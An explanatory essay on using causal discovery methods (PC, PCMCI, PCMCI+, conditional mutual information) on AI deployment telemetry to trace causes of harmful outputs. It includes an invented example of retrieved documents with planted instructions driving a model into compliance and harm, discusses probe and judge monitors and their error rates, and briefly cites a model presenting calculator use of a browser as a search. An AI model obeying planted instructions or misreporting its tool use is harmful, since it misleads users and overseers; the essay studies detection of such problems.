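# Can conditional independence tests on deployment logs find the causes of harmful AI outputs?

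## The question, the logs and the basic terms

Causal discovery is the branch of statistics that tries to work out which variables in a system influence which others from records of the system running, without experiments. *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (Hasan, Hossain and Gani, 2023) explains that researchers in medicine and other fields use it where experiments would be too expensive or unethical. The PC algorithm, one of its oldest methods, starts with every pair of variables linked and deletes the link between two variables if a statistical test finds them independent.

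Deployed AI systems look like a natural place to try conditional independence tests. Suppose a company runs a language-model service, and the share of harmful outputs has gone up this week. The company has deployment telemetry, meaning time-stamped records of the service's inputs, internal signals, actions and outputs, with hundreds of signals per request. It wants to find the cause, which could be a new model version, a poisoned web page among the documents the service searches, a changed filter setting or a different mix of users. Several of these probably changed in the same week.

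In the spring of 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, had got worse. The complaints were about quality rather than harm, but the case shows how hard it can be to find causes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes: a lower default reasoning effort from March 4, a bug from March 26 that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once sat idle for over an hour, and an instruction to be brief, added to the system prompt on April 16. Each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first the engineers found it hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. They identified the effect of the brevity instruction by experiment, removing lines from the prompt and rerunning evaluations.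 A method limited to logs would have had to find all three changes from the records alone.

### What a log contains

A request to such a service passes through several parts. A retriever fetches documents, the model calls tools such as a web browser, filters check text on its way in or out, and each part can write its own record. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for these records. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists fields for the chat history, the system instructions, the retrieved documents with a relevance score for each, the arguments and results of tool calls, and an evaluator's score and label for the output. It has separate fields for the model that the application requested and the model that actually answered, but none for the model's internal activations or for what a filter did. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* makes the event that holds the full text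 of inputs and outputs opt-in, so two services can follow the standard and leave very different logs.

For investigating incidents, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep the inputs and outputs of every component, including guardrail classifiers, along with the model's reasoning text, time stamps, and anonymised user and session identifiers. It warns that the reasoning text may not match the computation that produced the answer. Separate change logs record changes to the system, such as new training data or edits to the code around the model, and an analyst has to join them to the request records.

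The records also arrive at different rates. In *LLMRCA*, Tan, He and colleagues built a fault-finding system for an application that answers questions from retrieved documents. They polled processor and memory figures every 10 seconds, while the application logged its own steps as they happened. To line these up, they averaged the metrics between each request's start and end and attached every log line time-stamped in that interval. They also turned text into numbers, such as the length of a prompt or a similarity score between texts. Choices like these produce every column that an independence test uses.

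Internal signals reach the log through *activation probes*, small classifiers that read the numbers inside a model while it generates and score them for a property such as harmful intent. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts that probes began as a way to find out what information a model holds and where, and that researchers later turned them into safety monitors. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) lists problems that keep operators from adopting probes widely, so many logs will have no column for probe scores.

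*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes open-source software that runs probes on live traffic. The software logs the probe's verdict, but it records only the shape and number type of the activations, not their values. A background probe reads from a queue that holds 32 entries by default. When the queue overflows, the software discards the oldest entries, so under heavy load the probe's verdict may be based on incomplete data. A probe on the generation path can also abort the request, so its verdict is both a measurement and a cause of what happens next.

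### Who assigns the harm label

The column that matters most to the operator records whether an output was harmful, and another model often fills it in. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, and took all their misbehaviour labels from graders running on GPT-5 Thinking. Each grader labelled only the final turn. Human reviewers may see only some of the interactions. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents passes on only those that appear problematic.

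Automated judges vary widely in accuracy. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four of them with the majority verdict of human labellers on 596 model outputs. Three general-purpose language models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful outputs. A purpose-built classifier caught 97%, but the published figures imply that it also flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. That error rate is tolerable when nearly half the outputs are harmful, as in this test set, but in traffic where only 1% are, it would give about sixteen false alarms for every true one. Ordinary traffic is probably easier to judge than jailbreak attempts, so the actual ratio should be lower. On adversarial outputs, however, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found automated judges only slightly better than chance, using 6,442 human-verified samples. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria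 and Harm Categories* (2026) found judges weaker on regulated advice, such as finance, than on explicit content, such as violence.

Label errors that are spread evenly across the traffic mostly weaken the associations in a log. Errors that depend on an upstream factor are more dangerous because they create associations. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared an AI judge's labels with a human's on 855 pairs of answers, one produced with the assistant's stored memory and one without it. Memory raised the unsafe share from 9.7% to 20.7% by the human's labels and from 13.3% to 33.6% by the judge's. Memory did raise harm, but nearly half of the increase in the judge's labels came from the judge's own errors, because it called safe answers unsafe far more often when they were produced with memory. An independence test on the judge's labels would treat the whole increase as an effect of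 memory on harm.

### A small system with a known answer

It helps to have a case where the truth is not in doubt. The system below is invented, numbers included. It has three yes/no variables, each one time step after the last:

- R: the retriever returned a contaminated document, one in which somebody has planted instructions.
- M: the model's internal state is "compliant", meaning that it is disposed to carry out whatever the text in front of it asks.
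- H: the output is harmful.

The true structure is R → M → H. Contaminated documents turn up in a tenth of requests, so P(R) = 0.1. They make compliance much likelier: P(M | R) = 0.8, against P(M | not R) = 0.1. Compliance in turn makes harm likelier: P(H | M) = 0.05, against P(H | not M) = 0.002. Averaging over the two states of the model gives the rates that an operator would see first:

P(H | R) = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.002 = 0.0404

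P(H | not R) = 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.002 = 0.0068

Harm is about six times as common after a contaminated document. In 100,000 requests the expected counts are:

| Contaminated document (R) | Compliant state (M) | Requests | Harmful outputs | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 8,000 | 400 | 5% |
| yes | no | 2,000 | 4 | 0.2% |
| no | yes | 9,000 | 450 | 5% |
| no | no | 81,000 | 162 | 0.2% |

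The overall harm rate in the invented log is 1,016 in 100,000, or about 1%, which makes the analysis easier for any statistical method than it would be with rarer harms. One misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked, in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents the action as a search, occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) warns that the company's simulation method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The invented log also makes the analysis easier by recording M and H without error.

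### The rate of harm and the single case

After harm occurs, people bring two easily confused questions to a log. An operator may want to know what raises the rate of harmful outputs. A victim, a regulator or an incident team may want to know what caused this particular output, which is *single-case attribution*. Philosophers call these type causation and token causation. *From Type to Token* (2026) explains that a type claim concerns kinds of events and is supported by regularities across a population, while a token claim concerns one event and depends on what would have happened to that event under different conditions.

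Conditional independence (CI) tests check whether two variables are independent given others. They are calculated on populations, so they provide evidence about the rate of harmful outputs. In the invented log, 404 of the 10,000 requests with a contaminated document end in harm. If the retriever had returned clean documents for those 10,000 requests, about 68 would have ended in harm. An operator who removes the contaminated documents can therefore expect about 336 fewer harmful outputs.

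If contamination never makes the model less compliant, and compliance never prevents harm, a clean document would have prevented the harm in 336 of the 404 cases but not in the other 68. Four of the 68 can be identified because the model was not compliant, and a contaminated document does harm only through compliance. The remaining 400 cases all have the same values in the three columns, so the log can't be used to tell the 336 from the other 64. For any one of those 400, we can say only that there is an 84% probability that a clean document would have prevented the harm.

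Formal definitions of a token cause require more than a graph. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025) gives Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition, which uses a full causal model and a context, meaning the values of the background factors in that one case. Roughly, an event is a cause if changing it would change the outcome while certain other variables stay at the values they actually took. CI tests don't provide the model's equations or the context. In practice, one can instead rerun the request with the suspect factor changed, which is why Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include the exact model version, temperature and random seed.

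### Graphs and independence

A *causal graph* has an arrow from X to Y if changing X can change Y directly, that is, without going through another variable in the graph. The invented system has no arrow from R to H, but if the log had no column for M, the correct graph of the remaining two variables would be R → H.

Two variables are *conditionally independent* given a third if, once you know the third, knowing one of them doesn't help you predict the other. In the table above, R and H are conditionally independent given M, because the harm rate is 5% among compliant requests and 0.2% among the rest, with or without a contaminated document.

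*D-separation* is the rule for reading such independences off a graph. Under this rule, two variables are independent given a set of others if that set blocks every path between them. Whether a path is blocked depends on its shape, and Hasan and colleagues build the rule from three shapes. In two of them, the chain and the fork, conditioning on the middle variable blocks the path. R → M → H is a chain. A model update that changes both the length of answers and the refusal rate forms a fork, so within one model version, length and refusals are unrelated if nothing else connects them.

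A *collider*, a variable with two arrows running into it, works the opposite way. The path through it is blocked until one conditions on the collider or on something downstream of it. Log retention can do this unintentionally. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, but for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Suppose a service flags a request if it contains planted instructions or if the account has a record of abuse, and last week's full log shows that the two are independent. Last year's log keeps only flagged requests, so every request in it without planted instructions comes from an account with a record of abuse. The retention rule alone has created a strong negative association between the two.

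Different graphs can imply the same independences. The graphs R → M → H, R ← M → H and R ← M ← H all imply only one independence, between R and H given M, so CI tests on the three columns can't tell them apart. Such graphs form a *Markov equivalence class*. Its members have the same links and the same colliders (counting only colliders whose two causes have no link between them), and can differ only in the direction of other arrows. In the invented log, only R → M → H fits the time stamps, because retrieval comes before the internal state and the internal state comes before the output.

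### What the tests take for granted

Inferring a graph from independences in data requires assumptions, which *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) sets out. One is the *causal Markov condition*, under which each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its direct causes. In the invented log, this means that R adds no information about H once M is known. Under this condition, every d-separation in the graph implies an independence in the data.

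Inferring the graph's structure from independences in the data requires *faithfulness*, the assumption that every independence comes from that structure and not from effects that happen to cancel. If a contaminated document also triggered a stricter filter, and the filter removed exactly as much harm as the document added, R and H would look unrelated although R affects H by two routes. A filter that adjusts itself to hold the harm rate steady would push towards this balance by design, so the balance need not be a coincidence.

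*Causal sufficiency* is the assumption that no unrecorded variable influences two recorded ones. For example, an attacker might plant documents and also send manipulative prompts that lead to harm without passing through M. If the log has no column for the attack, R and H stay associated even among requests with the same M, and PC keeps a false link between them. A related method, FCI, allows for such hidden common causes and marks the links it cannot determine.

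Averin and colleagues add that the tests must be correct on a finite sample, which they call arguably the most fragile assumption in practice. If a test detects a dependence that doesn't exist, a spurious link stays in the graph, and if it misses a real dependence, a real link is deleted. Both errors are harder to avoid when harms are rare. In the invented log, testing whether R matters once M is fixed requires comparing harm rates among non-compliant requests, and the contaminated group has only four harmful outputs.

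## How PC-style tests build a causal graph from time-lagged logs

The PC algorithm is named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. In the invented log, a contaminated document (R) makes the model compliant (M), and compliance leads to harm (H). PC recovers that structure by comparing a few rates. Real logs are harder to analyze, partly because each record of a running service resembles the one before it. PCMCI, the main version for time series, chooses its tests differently to account for this resemblance.

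### The algorithm

Colombo and Maathuis (2012), in *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning*, describe PC in three steps.

The first step finds the links and ignores their direction. PC starts with a link between every pair of variables. It tests each pair with nothing held fixed and deletes the link if the two are independent. It then retests the remaining linked pairs while holding one other variable fixed, then two, and so on, choosing these variables only from those still linked to one member of the pair. If holding a set of variables fixed makes the pair independent, PC deletes the link and stores the set as the pair's *separating set*. The search ends when no variable has enough neighbours left to form a larger set.

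Testing only sets of neighbours is enough because, in a causal graph, if two variables have no direct link, the direct causes of one or the other will separate them. Those causes are still among the neighbours as long as the tests are right. An older method, SGS, tried every possible set, which with 20 variables can mean 262,144 sets for a single pair.

The second step looks for colliders. For every trio X – Z – Y in which X and Y have no link, PC checks whether Z is in their separating set. If Z were the middle of a chain or a fork, it would have to be in that set, so if it isn't, PC draws X → Z ← Y.

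The third step applies orientation rules named after Christopher Meek until nothing changes:

1. If X → Z – Y, and X and Y have no link, draw Z → Y. The opposite arrow would make Z a collider, and the second step has already ruled that out.
2. If X → Z → Y and there is an undirected link X – Y, draw X → Y. The opposite arrow would close a loop.
3. If X – Y is undirected, and X – Z → Y and X – W → Y where Z and W have no link, draw X → Y. The opposite arrow would force either a loop or a new collider.

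*A Review on Algorithms for Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (Yu, Li and Liu, 2016) gives a fourth rule, which matters only when the analyst has fixed some arrows in advance.

PC returns a partly directed graph called a CPDAG. An edge is an arrow if it has the same direction in every graph in the Markov equivalence class, and a plain line otherwise. PC provably returns the correct CPDAG if faithfulness and causal sufficiency hold and the independence tests make no errors.

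### Running it by hand

In the invented log, all three pairs are related when nothing is held fixed, so all three links survive the first round.

Next, PC repeats the tests with one variable held fixed. R and H are independent given M, so PC deletes R – H and stores {M}. It keeps M – H because compliance raises the harm rate whether or not the document was contaminated. It also keeps R – M because, among harmful outputs, the model complied in 400 of the 404 cases with a contaminated document but in only 450 of the 612 without one.

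This leaves R – M – H. M is in the separating set of R and H, so it isn't a collider, and none of Meek's rules applies. PC therefore finds the correct links but can't determine the direction of either one.

A second cause of M changes that. Let L mean that the prompt is long, which is true of a fifth of requests and has nothing to do with contamination. Suppose that with a contaminated document the model is compliant in 96% of long-prompt requests and 76% of short-prompt ones, and without one in 30% and 5%. (The averages are still 80% and 10%, so the earlier table holds.) These are the tests that decide the new graph:

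| Pair | Held fixed | What the log shows | PC's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, L | nothing | 10% of documents contaminated, with long and short prompts alike | delete, store the empty set |
| L, M | nothing | compliant in 36.6% of long-prompt and 12.1% of short-prompt requests | keep |
| L, H | nothing | harm in 2.0% of long-prompt and 0.8% of short-prompt requests | keep for now |
| L, H | M | same harm rate for long and short prompts | delete, store {M} |
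| R, H | M | same harm rate with and without contamination | delete, store {M} |

The set that separates R from L doesn't contain M, so PC orients R – M – L as R → M ← L. Holding M fixed would have been a mistake, since it makes R and L dependent. Among compliant requests in the log, 63% of those with short prompts had a contaminated document, against 26% of those with long prompts, because a long prompt is another possible explanation for the compliance.

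Rule 1 then orients M – H as M → H, because R → M and there is no link between R and H. PC has now oriented the whole graph without using time stamps, but it could orient the link between M and H only because M has two unrelated causes.

### What one wrong test does

Those comparisons used exact rates. A log of only 500 requests, with counts as close to their expected values as whole numbers allow, has five harmful outputs. Four come from the 85 compliant requests and two from the 50 requests with a contaminated document, because the two groups overlap.

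Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.003 for M and H and about 0.08 for R and H. At the usual 5% level, PC keeps the link between M and H. It treats R and H as independent, deletes their link and stores the empty set as their separating set.

Deleting that link was correct, since R has no direct effect on H, and the undirected graph R – M – H is still right. But the separating set wrongly omits M, so PC draws R → M ← H, which the operator reads as harmful outputs causing the model's internal state. In a larger graph, Meek's rules would orient other links based on the wrong arrow from H to M. Yu and colleagues warn that an error early in the search can cause many errors in the final graph.

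Two partial remedies exist, but neither restores a real link that a test has deleted. PC can recheck each trio against every candidate separating set, not just the first one it found. Here the empty set and {M} both appear to separate R and H, but only one of them contains M, so PC marks the trio as ambiguous and draws no collider. The analyst can also forbid arrows that run backwards in time, which rules out H → M.

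The result can also depend on the order of the columns. For example, three signals in 60 records might each have a correlation of 0.3 with the other two. Each correlation is significant (p ≈ 0.02), but holding the third signal fixed reduces it to 0.23, which is not significant (p ≈ 0.08). PC therefore deletes the link between the first pair it tests this way, then the link between the second. The last pair has no neighbour left to hold fixed, so its link survives, and the column order determines which pair that is.

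Colombo and Maathuis showed how much the order of the variables can change PC's output when there are many variables and few records. They ran PC on the activity of 5,361 yeast genes in 63 organisms, with the genes in 25 random orders. Each run found about 5,000 links, and about 2,000 of those appeared in half of the runs or fewer. They also compared the causal effects inferred from each run with the results of gene-knockout experiments. Some orders did much better than a ranking published earlier from the same data, and others did no better than guessing.

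Their fix, *PC-stable*, keeps every variable's list of neighbours unchanged until all tests of a given size are finished, as Averin and colleagues explain. The order of the columns then has no effect on which links survive. In the example of three signals, PC-stable deletes all three links. The result is reproducible, but the graph no longer shows that the signals are related.

### Turning a log into a time series

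Treating each request as a separate row, as above, misses causes that act across requests. For example, a poisoned page can stay in the search index for hours, and a filter may tighten after a burst of harmful outputs. To find such effects, the analyst divides time into bins and records a count, average or share for each signal in each bin.

Each signal then becomes several variables, one for the current bin and one for each earlier bin up to a maximum lag. A link from R(t−1) to M(t) means contamination in one bin affects compliance in the next. Every lagged link points forward in time, because a later bin can't affect an earlier one. Orienting links within a single bin still requires the collider rule and Meek's rules.

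A log records only one history of the service, so the method has to treat successive moments as repeated samples of the same process. This assumes *stationarity*, meaning that the causal links stay the same throughout. A new model version partway through the log violates this assumption. Daily cycles are also a problem. *DCD* (2026) points out that PCMCI+, a later version of PCMCI, runs on the raw series, so trends and seasonal swings enter its tests.

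Bin width is a compromise. A request goes from retrieval to output in seconds, so one-minute bins put R, M and H in the same bin, and time order no longer separates them. Narrower bins leave the harm column mostly empty. At 1,000 requests a minute and the invented log's harm rate, a one-minute bin holds about ten harmful outputs, but with one-second bins, only about one bin in six holds any. Slowly sampled signals also limit how narrow the bins can usefully be. If a service polls its processor load every 10 seconds, one-second bins just repeat each reading ten times.

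In *Detecting causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets*, Runge, Nowack and colleagues (2017) recommend a generous maximum lag, extending to the last lag at which signals are still clearly associated. Extra lags mostly add computing time in PCMCI, the method they introduce there. But ten one-minute lags cover only ten minutes. To detect the effect of something that happened a day earlier, the analyst would need 1,440 one-minute lags or wider bins.

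### Why autocorrelation breaks plain PC

Load, user mix and traffic drift slowly, so each value is close to the last. This *autocorrelation* does two kinds of damage.

Standard tests can find relations that don't exist because they assume that every record is independent of the others. Suppose two unrelated series each retain 95% of their previous value from one record to the next. By a standard approximation, 500 records of them contain about as much information about their correlation as 26 independent records would. A test that treats all 500 as independent and aims for a 5% false-positive rate will report a relation about two times in three.

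PC also misses real links, which then leads to false ones. In *Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets*, Runge (2020) traces this in a simulated system with strong autocorrelation and 500 time steps, where signal A affects signal B one step later. PC tests A(t−1) against B(t) while holding A(t−2) fixed. But A(t−2) almost determines A(t−1), so little variation in A(t−1) is left, and B(t) is noisy because the test doesn't condition on B's own past. The test therefore misses the effect, and PC deletes the link.

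A(t−2) is still related to B(t) through A(t−1). PC would have to hold A(t−1) fixed to detect that this relation is indirect, but A(t−1) is no longer a neighbour of B(t), so PC keeps a false link from A(t−2) to B(t). This link would at least give the operator the right cause, though at the wrong delay. Elsewhere in the same simulation, PC misses a link from A to a third signal and reports one from B instead, which is the wrong cause.

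### PCMCI

PCMCI first makes a rough list of likely direct causes for every signal, then uses those lists to test each possible link.

The first stage, *PC1*, takes one signal at a time, say harm. With four signals and ten lags, H(t) has 40 candidate causes, including its own past values. PC1 drops the candidates that show no association with H(t) and ranks the rest by strength. It retests each survivor while holding the strongest other candidate fixed, then the two strongest, then the three strongest, and re-ranks after every round. For each survivor, it tries only one combination of a given size, whereas PC would go through all of them.

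If the bins are fine enough to separate the stages of the invented system, M(t−1) should have the strongest association with H(t). R(t−2) is also associated with H(t), because contamination leads to compliance one step later and to harm the step after that. This association disappears once PC1 holds M(t−1) fixed, so PC1 drops R(t−2).

PC1 is deliberately lenient. A strict threshold makes the list miss real causes, which leads to more false links in the second stage, and this is worse than including a few irrelevant signals. For linear tests, Runge and colleagues try thresholds between 0.1 and 0.4, which aren't error rates in the usual sense, and use a model-selection score to choose one.

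The second stage is the *momentary conditional independence* (MCI) test. For every pair of signals and every lag τ, including those that PC1 dropped, it asks whether

X(t−τ) is independent of Y(t), given the listed causes of Y(t) other than X(t−τ), and the listed causes of X(t−τ).

Holding the causes of Y fixed removes common causes and indirect routes. In theory that would be enough. The causes of X are there to deal with autocorrelation, and a small linear system shows how:

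X(t) = a·X(t−1) + e(t)

Y(t) = b·Y(t−1) + u(t)

Here e and u are noise drawn independently at every step, and X has no effect on Y. The listed cause of X(t−τ) is X(t−τ−1), and the listed cause of Y(t) is Y(t−1). Removing the influence of these causes leaves e(t−τ) from X(t−τ) and u(t) from Y(t), which are independent draws, as an ordinary test requires. If the test conditioned only on Y's past, X would keep its autocorrelation and the false positives would return.

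The same step makes link strengths comparable. If X adds c·X(t−1) to Y, the MCI correlation at lag one is

c·σₑ / √(σᵤ² + c²·σₑ²)

where σₑ and σᵤ are the standard deviations of the two noise terms. The carry-over terms a and b don't appear. With c = 0.4 and equal noise the correlation is 0.37, whether the signals drift slowly or change at random. An operator could use such values to rank suspected causes, as long as effects simply add up, which is doubtful for rare yes/no events like harm.

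### How well it did in simulations

Runge and colleagues tested PCMCI on simulated systems with known links. They drew 20 random networks at each size, from 2 to 100 signals, and generated 100 datasets from each network. In the main linear experiment, every dataset had 150 time steps, all the links between signals were equally strong, and the maximum lag was five.

Nearly all the causal methods kept false positives at or below the intended 5%, but plain PC had rates of up to 25% on some strongly autocorrelated pairs. The most direct alternative, a form of Granger causality, tests each link while holding the whole recorded past fixed. It found about 80% of true links with five signals and 40% with 20, and it couldn't run beyond 30 signals because there were more variables to hold fixed than time steps. PCMCI still worked beyond 30 signals, and with ten signals, 99% of links had a better than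 70% chance of detection.

With 100 signals, PC1's lists contained more than 80% of the true causes, but more than 80% of the entries were wrong. PCMCI tolerates these errors because it uses the lists only to choose what to hold fixed in the second stage.

A climate example shows why the choice of those variables matters. Pacific sea temperatures affect air temperatures in British Columbia two months later. Runge and colleagues added an artificial signal that mostly copied the Pacific series and had no effect on the Canadian temperatures. When the test held every other variable fixed, it found the true link in only 53% of runs, because holding the copy fixed weakened the measured effect. Adding six more irrelevant signals cut this to 40%, while PCMCI's detection rate stayed above 80%. Deployment telemetry contains many near-copies, such as token counts, latency and cost, so a test that holds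 everything fixed would probably miss true links there too.

Measurement error is a bigger worry for AI logs. Random error up to a quarter the size of the system's own noise had little effect on PCMCI's results. When the two were about equal, PCMCI no longer kept false positives at the intended rate, because conditioning on a badly measured common cause doesn't remove its influence. Probe scores and automated harm labels could easily be that noisy.

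Runge and colleagues also argue that a missing link is more reliable evidence than a link that is present. A hidden common cause can create a link, whereas relying on a missing link requires only faithfulness and a test strong enough to have detected a real one. This would help an operator rule out a suspected cause, but harms are rare, so tests on them are weak, and a missing link will often just mean there was too little data.

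### Links within the same bin

PCMCI assumes that no signal affects another within the same bin, but *PCMCI+* allows such effects. It builds a list of lagged causes for each signal, much as PC1 does, then links every same-bin pair. It tests these links and the lagged links from the lists, each time holding fixed the listed lagged causes of both signals and some combination of same-bin neighbours. It then uses colliders and Meek's rules to orient as many same-bin links as it can.

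At this stage, autocorrelation helps PCMCI+ orient links between variables measured on the same day. If yesterday's filter setting affects today's, the direction of that link is already known from time order. Today's setting may also have an undirected link with today's refusal rate. PCMCI+ can orient this second link too if yesterday's setting has no direct link to today's refusal rate. Without the autocorrelation in the filter setting, the second link would stay undirected.

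Runge simulated five strongly autocorrelated signals over 500 time steps. At a 1% significance level, PCMCI+ found 66% of the lagged links and 87% of the same-time links, with false positive rates below 1%. It oriented 75% of the true same-time links correctly. PCMCI+ assumes that same-time effects contain no loops. If a filter reacts to harm and reduces it within one time bin, the two affect each other in a loop that the graph can't represent.

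In October 2026 Runge corrected the algorithm, because the published version could stop too early and leave superfluous signals on the lists. In reruns of the linear simulations, no average score changed by more than 0.01. But with strong autocorrelation, the two versions gave different graphs in up to 12% of runs with five signals and 59% with 20. An operator has one log and gets one graph, so it matters which version produced it. The Tigramite software package has included the correction since version 6.0.

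### Later comparisons

The original simulations largely met PCMCI's assumptions. *CausalCompass* (Yi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared PCMCI and 10 other methods in eight scenarios designed to violate those assumptions, including hidden common causes, measurement error, missing data and a mix of continuous and yes/no variables. The systems had 10 or 15 signals and 500 or 1,000 time steps, and the comparison took more than 110,000 runs. No method was best in every scenario, but deep-learning methods, which train neural networks to predict each series from the others, did best in most.

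That counts against treating PCMCI as the default. But Yi and colleagues reported each method at the settings that scored best against the true graph. An operator has no true graph to tune on, so every method would probably score lower in practice. Yi and colleagues also mainly measured how well each method ranks true links above false ones, but an operator deciding whether to act on a particular link needs the error rate too.

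PCMCI had low error rates in a smaller test. *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* (2026) ran it on simulated systems of three series with outside influences. When the data included some of those influences, 5.2% of the links PCMCI reported were false. When the data included none of them, 6.2% were false, compared with 12.9% for an ordinary autoregressive model. These systems were much smaller than a production log with hundreds of signals.

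### Counting the tests

Suppose the log has 50 signals and the analyst uses 10 lags. Each signal then has 500 candidate causes, so PC1 begins with 25,000 tests. The MCI stage runs another 25,000.

The number of tests in between depends on how fast the lists shrink. Runge and colleagues put the first stage at N³τ² tests for N signals and τ lags in the worst case, where PC1 never drops a candidate. Here that is 12.5 million tests. More realistically, the opening round might leave 100 candidates per signal, about as many as would pass a threshold of 0.2 by chance alone. The rest of PC1 would then take at most 495,000 tests. Plain PC could need far more, with about 3 billion tests for conditioning sets of two variables alone if no links dropped out.

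Links that appear by chance are a larger problem than computing time, which is manageable for simple tests. If no signal had any effect on any other, 25,000 MCI tests at the 5% level would still produce about 1,250 links, and about 25 of them would point at the harm column. The usual remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false links among those reported. *Time series causal discovery with variable lags* (2026) used it when running PCMCI over six lags.

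The correction requires much stronger evidence. For a single link to pass among 25,000 tests, its p-value has to be below 0.000002. Tests that get their p-values by shuffling the data need many shuffles to reach values that low. The original PCMCI software used 500 shuffles for conditional mutual information, which can't produce a p-value below about 0.002, so the correction would accept nothing unless roughly 1,000 links had p-values that low. An operator who cares only about harm can limit the final stage to the 500 links that point at the harm column. The correction would then need about 20 such links, but most incidents probably have fewer causes than that, so the operator would still need many more shuffles per test.

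## Measuring dependence with mutual information, and how much data it takes

PC and PCMCI can use any test of conditional independence. When the relation between signals may be nonlinear, a common choice is conditional mutual information (CMI), the average information that X gives about Y beyond what Z already gives. CMI is zero exactly when X and Y are conditionally independent given Z. An estimate from a finite log is almost never exactly zero, even when the true CMI is zero, so the test needs enough records to tell a real dependence from chance. For harmful outputs, the number of records needed depends mostly on how many harms the log contains and how accurate their labels are.

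### From entropy to transfer entropy

The *entropy* of a variable measures how uncertain its value is:

Ent(Y) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 nats. The harm column in the invented log has an entropy of only 0.057 nats, because guessing "harmless" is right 99% of the time.

*Mutual information* is the average fall in the entropy of Y when one learns X:

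I(X; Y) = Ent(Y) − Ent(Y | X) = Σ p(x, y) ln [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

For contaminated documents (R) and harm (H), this means comparing the harm rate in each group with the overall rate of 1.016%. Write D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) for the gap between two rates. Then

I(R; H) = 0.1 × D(0.0404, 0.01016) + 0.9 × D(0.0068, 0.01016) = 0.1 × 0.0260 + 0.9 × 0.00064 ≈ 0.0032 nats

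So knowing whether the document was contaminated removes about 6% of the uncertainty about harm.

CMI makes the same comparison among records that share a value of Z, then averages over those values:

I(X; Y | Z) = Σ p(x, y, z) ln [ p(x, y | z) / (p(x | z) p(y | z)) ]

In the invented log, contamination makes no difference to the harm rate once M is fixed. Every logarithm in the sum is therefore ln 1 = 0, so I(R; H | M) = 0. The reverse test gives I(M; H | R) ≈ 0.0078, so harm still depends on compliance once R is known.

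*Transfer entropy* applies CMI to time series:

TE(X → Y) = I(past of X; Y(t) | past of Y)

Transfer entropy from X to Y conditions on Y's own past, so it measures only what X's past adds to the prediction of Y. Unlike PCMCI's test, it doesn't condition on any other series. In the invented system, transfer entropy from retrieval to harm is therefore positive even though retrieval affects harm only through M.

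Partial correlation, the usual alternative, measures only straight-line relations. Suppose a third of prompts are short, a third medium and a third long, with harm rates of 2%, 0.5% and 2%. The correlation between length and harm is exactly zero, but the mutual information is 0.0020 nats. Partial correlation can also miss an effect that changes sign. If contaminated documents raise harm under one model version and lower it under another, the two effects can cancel. They can't cancel in CMI, because it averages terms that are never negative.

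These advantages disappear in simple cases. If all the variables are jointly Gaussian, CMI equals −½ ln(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the partial correlation. Two yes/no variables with zero correlation are always independent, so for R and H alone, mutual information detects no dependence that correlation would miss.

### Estimating CMI from records

When every column holds categories, the analyst can replace the probabilities in the formula with observed frequencies. The *G-test* then multiplies the result by twice the number of records:

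G = 2N × (estimated I)

If the variables are independent, G approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, so for two yes/no variables it exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The 100,000 requests in the invented log give G ≈ 634 for R and H.

Probe scores and latencies are continuous, so the analyst would have to sort them into bins before counting. Runge (2017), in *Conditional independence testing based on a nearest-neighbor estimator of conditional mutual information*, instead uses distances between records:

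1. Add a little noise to break ties, then replace each value with its rank in its column.
2. For each record, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in X, Y and Z together, where distance means the largest gap in any one column.
3. Count the records that lie within that distance in Z alone (k_Z), in X and Z (k_XZ), and in Y and Z (k_YZ).
4. Combine the counts as ψ(k) + ψ(k_Z) − ψ(k_XZ) − ψ(k_YZ) and average over all records. Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large numbers.

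For example, suppose a record has 100 others close to it in Z, of which 20 are also close in X and 20 are also close in Y. If X and Y were independent given Z, about 20 × 20 / 100 = 4 records would be close in all three. If 10 actually are, this record contributes roughly ln(10/4) = 0.92 nats.

No formula gives the distribution of this estimate by chance in a finite sample, so Runge approximates it by shuffling the data. Each record receives the X value of one of its nearest neighbours in Z, chosen at random, without using any value twice where possible. This breaks any direct link between X and Y but roughly preserves how each relates to Z. The analyst repeats the shuffle, say 1,000 times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles with an estimated CMI at least as high as that of the original data.

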